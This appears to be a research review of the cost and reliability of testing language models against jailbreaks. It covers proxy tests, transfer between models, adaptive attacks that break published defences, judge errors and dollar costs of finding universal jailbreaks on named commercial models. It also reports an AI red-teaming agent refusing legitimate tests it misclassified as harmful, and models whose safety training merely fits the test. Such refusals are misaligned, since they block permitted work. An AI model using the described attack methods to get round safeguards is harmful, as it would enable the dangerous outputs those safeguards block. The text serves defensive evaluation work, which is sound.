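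The method requires replies and ASRs from earlier models. For 50 models and 2,622 prompts, that is about 131,000 replies. A tester who starts with none and uses 50 probes per new model would have to assess about 51 new models to save as many replies as the preparation took. A tester who already has the earlier replies saves from the first new model, but saves little money. The study's defence experiments cost about $1,000 for about 1.5 million calls, and at that rate the full set of prompts costs less than $2 per model.

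The saving would be much larger if the map could predict the results of a slow attack suite. In principle it can predict any score, but Helm and colleagues tested it only on fixed prompts with no search. Predicting the results of the six-attack suite would first require running it on 50 earlier models, which would take about 7,200 GPU-hours.

Helm and colleagues' main judge also defines success loosely, counting any reply of at least 10 characters as a jailbreak unless it contains one of 30 stock refusal phrases. Because this judge relies on wording, a map based on the wording of replies may predict its verdicts especially well. This is less of a concern because the results were similar with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they did not check either judge against human labels.

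### Prediction of which jailbreaks transfer

A new model's internal similarity to other models can help predict which known jailbreaks will work on it. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and drew 10 replies from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, about 2 million replies in total. A single reply per prompt would have been unreliable, because for nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten replies ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

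To compare two models, the researchers recorded each model's activations on 10,000 ordinary prompts. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations in each model, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. If the lists always share 60 prompts, the similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43, because together they contain 140 different prompts. Similarities above 0.5 were rare.

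They then tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicts whether it succeeds at least once in ten tries on another. Prediction was never poor between very similar models. Between dissimilar models it varied, and for some pairs it was good. High similarity is therefore a good sign that results will carry over, but low similarity is not a reliable sign that they won't.

Angell and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. They count 380 model pairs, but each pair appears in both directions with the same values, so only 190 are distinct. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama 70B. They also compared activations from the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

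A further experiment supports a causal link between how similar two models are and how often jailbreaks transfer between them. The researchers trained three models to imitate the ordinary replies of three others, which made each pair more similar. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it imitated.

The measurement takes little compute. If the ordinary prompts average 50 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8,000 TFLOPs to process them all, or a minute and a half on an A100 at 30% utilisation. But the evaluator needs white-box access to both models and a full set of jailbreak results for one of them. The method also doesn't predict the new model's ASR, only which prompts are likely to work on it. An evaluator could use those predictions to decide which old prompts to try first.

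How well similar models predict an attack's success depends on the type of attack. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version of the study, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer to other models far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. They suggest that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A tester who relied on similar models to choose prompts could miss such a weakness.

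## When cheap tests and strong attacks disagree

Direct prompting ranked models well in the *Fast Proxies* study, but some models refuse nearly every plain request and are still easy to jailbreak. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis compared Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 100 AdvBench requests. All three refused more than 93% of the unmodified requests, and Qwen complied least often. The researchers then tried three prefills that differed only in small details of wording and format, and counted a success if any of them worked on a request. The ASR was 22% on Gemma, 90% on Llama and 99% on Qwen, so the model that ranked safest under direct prompting was the most vulnerable to prefilling.

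### What three models can show

This result is compatible with the correlation over 33 models. Its tau of 0.83 means that about 8.5% of model pairs are in the wrong order. A group of three models contains three pairs, of which 0.255 are wrong on average. A model can go from safest to weakest within its group only if at least two of the pairs are wrong, which can happen in at most 13% of groups (0.255 ÷ 2). Researchers have tested many groups, so finding one such exception is not very surprising, and it doesn't show how common exceptions are.

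Qwen's first place under direct prompting is also uncertain. Each model complied with fewer than 7 of the 100 requests. If Qwen complied with one and another model with six, a gap that wide would appear about 12% of the time between two equally compliant models.

The clearest disagreement here is between two cheap tests, not between a cheap test and a costly suite. Prefilling did not even give a stable order. With the standard prefill, the ASR was about 75% on Llama and 61% on Qwen, but a small change of format raised Qwen's to 98% and made it the weaker of the two. The costly attacks were erratic too. One version of GCG, which searched for a single string to use on every request, succeeded on only 1 of 100 requests against Qwen. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis changed the text that the search was trying to make the model write, the ASR rose to 57%. (They suspect that the first search simply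 failed.)

Tests of commercial models show a different problem, which is that models can tie. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent four models 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, trying each request ten times without a jailbreak. They then built 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques. A program combined the techniques at random for 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons.

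| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

Direct prompting did not rank any pair of models in the wrong order, and correctly identified Grok as the weakest. But it could not separate GPT-5.6 Sol from Gemini, even with 3,600 replies from each, although one had no universal jailbreaks and the other had many.

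A direct test of a commercial service may also measure how the service blocks requests rather than how the model responds. Many services block some requests before the model writes anything, and the one for Claude Fable 5 blocked every plain request this way. The test therefore did not show how Claude itself would respond to a disguised request that got through. The share of plain requests blocked also did not reliably indicate whether universal jailbreaks existed. In the chemical domain, the services for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol both blocked less than 3% of plain requests, but only Gemini had universal jailbreaks there.

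### Attacks adapted to a defence

The zeros in the table apply only to a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adjust to the defence. The original papers reported ASRs near zero for most of these defences. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, and others used a separate filter or a hidden check. Several were meant to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model that reads it.

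For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human testers. Most of the defences had an ASR above 90%. One had an ASR of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% on an adapted attack in the same setting. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so faulty judges do not explain the increase.

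Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not measure how much each attack needed. A defence with a final ASR of 96% may still have made attacks slower, so the study does not show that the defences were useless. Because the study also used different benchmarks for different defences, its results cannot confirm or refute a ranking.

The results show that a proxy and a suite can both underestimate a model's vulnerability. One of the 12 defences was circuit breakers, the training method that *Fast Proxies* used for its series of checkpoints. Nasr and colleagues reached an ASR of 100% against it with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The suite had no such adapted attack, so even a proxy that predicted the suite's results perfectly would have missed this weakness.

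### Training against the test

Direct prompting can predict robustness because broad safety training tends to improve both refusals of plain requests and resistance to attacks. The prediction fails if a developer improves only the refusals. Suppose a model complies with 2% of plain harmful requests, and the attack suite gets it to comply with 60%. The developer then trains it on thousands of plain harmful requests paired with refusals. The direct ASR falls to zero, which ties the model with the safest models on the proxy, but the suite's ASR only falls to 58%.

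A fixed test that takes little compute is especially easy to train against, because it uses the same few hundred inputs each time and a developer can run it after every change. A developer can do this without intending to cheat, since users do send plain harmful requests and there is good reason to train on them.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues report signs of such fitting. They gave several models a harmless request about writing a blog post and measured the probability each model assigned to the standard compliant opening used in attack datasets. Versions trained with circuit breakers and two other defences assigned it an extremely low probability, even though there was nothing to refuse. The researchers think the defences' training data probably contained similar openings. They tested only one request, but the result suggests that the defended models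 had partly learned to avoid a phrase.

Prefilling, the embedding-space test and GCG all rely on that opening, so a model that has learned to avoid it can look safer on two of the three proxies and on part of the suite, which keeps the correlation between them high. Direct prompting does not use the phrase, which may be one reason it ranked the models best, but a model that has learned to refuse plain requests can look safer on it in the same way. R2D2 is the clearest known case of a defence that works mainly against one kind of attack, since it resists attacks that aim for the standard opening but not PAIR. SafeRL, which became harder to break with templates but easier with GCG, may be another.

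Ordinary noise moves a result up or down at random, while fitting always makes the model look safer. Quadrupling the number of requests roughly halves the noise, but more requests of the same kind do not reduce the error from fitting. A tester can look for fitting by comparing the usual test with one that uses new requests in a different form, such as another language or a longer conversation. A large gap that appears in one model but not in others suggests fitting, although the new requests might just be harder for that model.

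Keeping some of the test secret also helps. Beyer and colleagues propose separate sets of requests for training and testing, with new test sets released regularly, perhaps every three months. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks before using them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. Their own test could become less informative in the same way, because they suggest that developers use its method to generate training data.

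### Errors in the proxy and the suite

Some disagreements between a proxy and a suite come from measurement errors in one or both. Small samples are the simplest cause. With 150 requests, two models that score 10 points apart may really be equal.

Judges can be worse, because a larger sample does not correct a judge that treats two models differently. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 87.5% of them and Claude to about 79%, a gap that chance would produce only 0.4% of the time. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and chance would produce a gap of that size 38% of the time. The judge had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5. (Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated scores from a chart, and they note that the original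 study had other evidence for its conclusion.)

In a large comparison of two judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT, their attack success rates (ASRs) differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. The gap can be far wider with a crude judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating requests into languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0% when a keyword search looked for refusals, but 2.7% when a language model judged the content of the replies.

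Apologies and warnings in a model's reply can also mislead a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges of which of two texts was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges helped but did not solve the problem. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had to replace their first judge because it tended to count a reply as a refusal if the model warned about the harm and then complied. Safety training often teaches models to apologise and warn, so these errors could make a trained model look safer than it is.

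False successes can be just as misleading. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers agreed with StrongREJECT on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies it had flagged as harmful. (The paper gives the share as 78%, apparently by swapping two figures.) In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for these errors and the lowest afterwards. False successes will therefore usually inflate the suite's ASR more than the ASR of direct prompting with one reply.

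The same paper proposes keeping only the requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 of 100 raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. But direct prompting needs at least 50 requests to rank models well, so a tester would have to find more such requests before using direct prompting as a proxy.

Small choices in the software can also change either result. Llama 2 begins each reply with an invisible space token, and some attack programs leave it out of the text they try to make the model produce. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's ASR was 91% with the token and 63% without it. This omission would make Llama 2 look much safer than a model that does not use the token. A single setting can change the proxy result too. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports that Pangu-Embedded-7B gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of plain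 requests in its normal mode and 25% in its reasoning mode, which moved it from near the top of a list of eight entries to second from last.

Using the same judges for the proxy and the suite inflates their measured correlation, but errors that affect each separately reduce it. The true agreement in *Fast Proxies* could therefore be higher or lower than a tau of 0.83.

### A two-stage plan

The obvious use of a proxy is to screen models before running the full suite. Suppose a tester wants to find the most robust of 33 models. Direct prompting takes 2.75 GPU-hours for all 33, and the full suite takes 144 GPU-hours for each of the best five. The total is about 724 GPU-hours, 85% less than the 4,760 needed to run the full suite on every model.

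If the proxy wrongly puts a weak model in the top five, the suite will probably expose the mistake, and the tester loses 144 GPU-hours. But if the proxy leaves out the best model, the tester won't find out under this plan, because the suite never runs on the other 28 models.

The chance that the best model drops out of the proxy's top five depends on where the proxy's errors fall. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and getting 8.5% of them wrong would mean about 45 wrong pairs, with each model in 2.7 of them on average. The best model drops out only if at least five others overtake it, which should be rare if the errors are spread evenly. But the errors may be concentrated on a few models. The proxy could put the best model in 17th place and make only small errors elsewhere, and its ranking would still have a tau of 0.83 and an r_s of 0.94.

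Errors are likely to be more common among the most robust models, because their direct ASRs are all close to zero. If eight models tie at zero and the tester picks five at random, the most robust one has a three-in-eight chance of being left out. Running the suite on all eight would avoid this and bring the total to about 1,157 GPU-hours, still less than a quarter of what the full evaluation takes. Direct prompting is safer for removing models that comply often, which the suite generally broke almost completely, than for picking a fixed number of top models.

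A defence fitted to the proxy can defeat the plan in two ways. First, fitted models may fill all five places and leave out every robust model. This can happen if many of the candidates are checkpoints from the same training run, because they may all be fitted. A single fitted model takes only one place, which is a small loss if its weakness shows up in the suite. The second way is worse. If the defence also fits the suite's attacks, the suite's results will support the wrong choice.

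### Which safeguards help

Random audits are the simplest safeguard. The tester runs the suite on a few randomly chosen excluded models, at 144 GPU-hours each, to check whether any of them does better than the five finalists. Three audits have only an 11% chance of including any particular model, so they would probably miss a single wrongly excluded one. They are better at showing that the proxy has stopped working. If 7 of the 28 excluded models were more robust than the weakest finalist, three audits would have a 59% chance of finding at least one of them, and five audits would have a 79% chance.

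A second proxy of another type can catch some mistakes with much less compute. In the comparison of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, prefilling revealed the weakness that direct prompting had missed. The plain requests and the three prefills took about 7 A100-hours for all three models, including judging. For the 33 models, the embedding-space test would add 13.75 GPU-hours. If the tester ran the suite on every model that either proxy placed in its top five, there would be at most ten finalists, and the total would be about 1,460 GPU-hours. The best model would then drop out only if both proxies left it out of their top five. That is less likely than one proxy making this error, but more likely than if the two proxies' errors were independent, because the tests share requests and usually judges. The second proxy should use a different judge if possible, and several wordings if it involves prefilling.

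Another option is to run the suite itself on fewer requests. With 20 requests it takes 9.6 GPU-hours per model, or 317 for all 33. Running the other 280 requests on the best five would bring the total to about 990 GPU-hours. This is only 267 more than the plan with direct prompting, and the first stage measures suite ASR itself, though imprecisely. A model with a suite ASR of 30% would have about 6 successes in 20, compared with 18 for a model at 90%. For a pool of 33 models, this seems the better choice. For 300 checkpoints, the first stage alone would take nearly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with 25 for direct prompting, so the proxy would be much more useful there.

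Timm and colleagues used a small first stage of this kind to choose jailbreaks. They tried each one on eight requests per domain and continued only if at least four worked. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing. However, their automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified. If the misses are spread evenly, the same jailbreak would appear to work on only 57% of requests and would pass 78% of the time. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to score it at 75%, the final threshold.

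The counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues argue that this does not change the ranking of the models, but they could measure the judge's miss rate only on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The 200 replies they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no true successes. Checking a sample of replies by hand is still useful, but the sample has to include enough true successes from each model being compared to measure the miss rate.

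None of these measures protects against a defence that fits both the proxy and the suite. Finding such a defence requires someone to design new attacks on the model that scores best. Random combinations can help them decide where to start, since for Gemini and Grok these worked best in nearly the same domains as the expert's combinations (r_s = 0.93 over ten pairs of model and domain). Human testers can also find weaknesses that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search. The comparison is unequal because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but a developer can give its testers an advantage by telling them how the defence works.

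## What it costs in dollars to break deployed models

A tester who uses a company's paid interface is charged for every token the model reads and writes. The most detailed dollar figures for this kind of testing come from the *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In July 2026, they estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

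Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is only a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak for those models, about $14,000.

### Average cost and cost of the first success

Running all 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The first stage, with eight requests per domain, took only 60,000. Candidates that passed this stage in a domain went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half went on to the domain's full set of 72.

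The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The implied totals are about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and these averages count minor variants of the same jailbreak separately. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first universal one.

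| Model | Plain average, all domains | First success, with screening | First success, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

(The ranges cover four domains. In biology, Grok and Gemini have the same lower bound as the other two models.)

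FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. This is wrong for biology, where the tests found no universal jailbreak for Grok. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain.

### The formula

The estimate for the first success is a product of four factors:

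cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The price per attempt is based on the number of tokens used and the company's published prices. It doesn't include labour or the cost of building the tools, and it appears to leave out the cost of the three automated judges.

The number of **attempts per candidate** depends on screening. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than 4. Each remaining candidate gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103. That is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one.

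**Candidates per success** is the number of candidates in the pool divided by the expected number that would pass both tests. To estimate that expected number, Timm and colleagues use a formula that discounts marginal jailbreaks. A candidate that worked on 70% of requests counts as about 0.01 of a success, one at 75% as 0.36 and one at 80% as 0.96.

The **redundancy** factor raises the cost if the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. Each jailbreak combines several of 67 techniques. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number used in either, ignoring any that every candidate uses. For *n* equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 + (*n* − 1) × their average similarity. For ten jailbreaks, it is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if their average similarity is 0.5, and 10 if they are identical.

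For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and, of 1,000 candidates, 100 pass the screen and 20 would pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and tests 50 candidates per success, which costs about $44. A redundancy factor of 3 raises the estimate to $131. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts, and the estimate with the same factor would be about $770.

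In the published estimates, screening cuts the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11 because most candidates are poor. A candidate that works on 10% of requests has a 0.5% chance of passing the screen, so testing it nearly always takes 8 attempts instead of 103. A shorter screen would save slightly more. For the median of Grok's five domains, the cost is $122 with 3 attempts per candidate, $164 with 8 and $323 with 30.

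The redundancy factor is harder to justify because it overstates the expected cost of searching this particular pool. Someone who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool will reach the first success equally soon, on average, whether or not the successes resemble one another. The factor is still relevant to how fragile an attacker's position is, because a developer might block all the near-duplicates with one fix, and an attacker who doesn't know the technique they share might find none of them.

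The formula can also reverse comparisons between domains. FAR.AI's announcement gives an average cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, the lowest of any domain. With the formula, the cost is $206, the highest of Grok's four vulnerable domains. Many similar jailbreaks would have this effect, since each one lowers the average but raises the redundancy factor.

### Where the $14,000 comes from

If no candidate is universal, the expected number of successes is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with 3, using a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 independent trials produce no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average to find a universal one.

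The published bound doesn't seem to follow from the rest of the formula. If almost nothing passes the screen, 333 candidates take about 2,700 attempts, so a total of $14,200 would mean more than $5 per attempt, whereas random search on Grok cost at most 9 cents. Without screening, the same total would be 41 cents per attempt, which is much more plausible. The bound is also the same for all four models, although their prices probably differ, and it doesn't change when the screen is removed. It may therefore describe an attacker who doesn't screen, in which case the bound for one who does would be about $1,100.

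The announcement's headline gap of more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000, compares a plain average with a bound from the formula. If both figures come from the formula without screening, the bound is 15 to 20 times the cost for Grok and only about 2 to 7 times the cost for Gemini. The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings widely, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

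### Random search as a proxy for an expert

The expert combined the same techniques as the random search but left out those that seemed unlikely to help. For Grok, 77% of the expert's 500 candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker would therefore need about 16 random candidates per universal jailbreak for Grok, compared with 1.3 of the expert's, and about 56 for Gemini, compared with 2.2.

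Random and expert search had closely correlated success rates (r_s = 0.93), but the correlation covers only Grok and Gemini, so part of it may reflect that Grok is weaker overall. Both searches also used the same pool of techniques, so the correlation can't show whether random search would predict the success of a method outside that pool.

As with direct prompting, the cheap test gives a reasonable ranking but a very poor estimate of how vulnerable a model is. A developer who saw that 1.8% of random combinations broke Gemini would badly underestimate what a skilled person could do with the same material.

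For an attacker who wants a single jailbreak, though, the expert may not be worth paying. Random search costs $58 or $278 in fees on average, which would buy at most a few hours of skilled work. Random search can also replace some of the expertise, because it shows which techniques raise or lower the success rate. An expert is more useful for finding many weaknesses, or for attacking models on which random search finds nothing.

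Expert work on well-defended models costs far more. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for people who develop ways to jailbreak models from leading companies. An Anthropic paper from 2025, which Timm and colleagues cite, has "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its title. Even 2,000 hours at $50 an hour would cost $100,000, seven times the leaderboard's lower bound.

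### What a result of zero means

None of the 1,000 random candidates was a universal jailbreak, so probably fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The estimate also depends on judges that missed nearly a quarter of the successes on weaker models.

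The pool also contains only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive ones partly because each needs its own search against the live model, which was feasible for a handful of requests but not for the whole test. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the suite is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

An attacker with one target spends much less than an evaluator who tests several models on 360 requests. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), a study of prompt injection, estimates that training an attacker by reinforcement learning may take 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. Jailbreaking a well-defended model might take many more queries. The leaderboard's bound applies to random search through one pool of fixed attacks, and another method could cost less.

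Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 requests. Six fixed ways of disguising each request succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%). TAP, the tree search related to PAIR, succeeded on 393 requests (5.0%), at least 23 times as many as the fixed disguises combined. About half of TAP's successes came at the first step, so it often needed little or no feedback from the model.

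These results are consistent with the leaderboard's zero, because a model can fail on some requests even if no reusable jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. Franco counted successes on single requests, many of them about less dangerous subjects, and the tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of the cybersecurity requests.

A success rate of zero may also not carry over to the next version of a model. When Franco tested Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback succeeded on 7.6% of requests, up from 0.4% on Fable 5. The attacker model was also newer, which may account for some of the increase. Franco's team ran out of credit during a further test of Fable 5.1 using PAIR and abandoned it because of the cost.

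Changes to safeguards can also make a result out of date. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the problem was dealt with, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Xander Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports in an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, though the work had become much harder.

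Finding a jailbreak can also cost almost nothing. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks that required little skill succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested.

### Prices for longer conversations

Multi-turn attacks spread a request over several messages, so each attempt requires paying for several replies. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a cost of 6.7 cents per attack in one run against six models, where successful attacks took 2.7 turns on average. The target models accounted for 4.6 cents and the attacker model for the other 2.

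That breakdown leaves out judging, which can be the largest expense. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an AI agent develops new attack strategies, spent $115.85 on two runs that together took about 15 hours. Three judges scored every reply, and judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending. If judging took the same share in *AMT-X*, an attack would cost 15 to 24 cents instead of 6.7. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) needed at least 100,000 judgements and used an older, cheaper model as the judge. This judge agreed with a newer model on 97% of a sample of 720 replies, but agreement between two models from the same company doesn't show that either is right.

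Once the agent in *AutoRISE* has found its strategies, testing another model costs $1 to $3, so the discovery cost matters much less to a developer who tests many models.

Prices per attack also don't account for failed attempts. *TRACE* (2026) compares the cost per success with and without a defence. For example, an attack that costs 10 cents per request and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per success. If a defence raises the cost to 15 cents per request and cuts the success rate to 5%, each success costs $3, or 15 times as much. This ratio measures how much a defence hinders an attack that it doesn't fully stop.

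A tester can't avoid the extra expense by using single messages as a proxy. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. With multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models. A ranking based on single messages could therefore be badly wrong for longer conversations.

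### Saving the tester's time

API fees may be a small part of the cost if a specialist has to set up every test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses and runs attacks from plain-language instructions. The authors work at Dreadnode, the security company that developed the agent. In their case study, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours on Llama Scout, an open Meta model served by a commercial host. It made 7,727 attempts, an average of about 11 attempts and 16 seconds per attack.

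The paper reports a success rate of 85%, based on 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. Only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks, and another 20 were partial ones. The other 152 findings match the number rated as low severity, so the 85% apparently includes 152 refusals counted as successes. If only full jailbreaks are counted, the run took about 27 seconds per success.

Dheekonda and colleagues contrast the three hours with weeks of manual work, but they did not time experts on the same task. They expect a full assessment, with more attacks and types of harm, to take days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model classifies them as harmful. Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how long it would take to break a newer, better-defended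 model.

### Results for newer models

Public results for models released since July mostly measure success rates, not costs. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra for requests about chemical weapons.

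If each attempt cost 10 cents, those rates would mean about $1.75 per success for Gemini and $7 for GPT. These amounts are not comparable with the leaderboard's $58 or $278, because succeeding once on one request is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of a domain.
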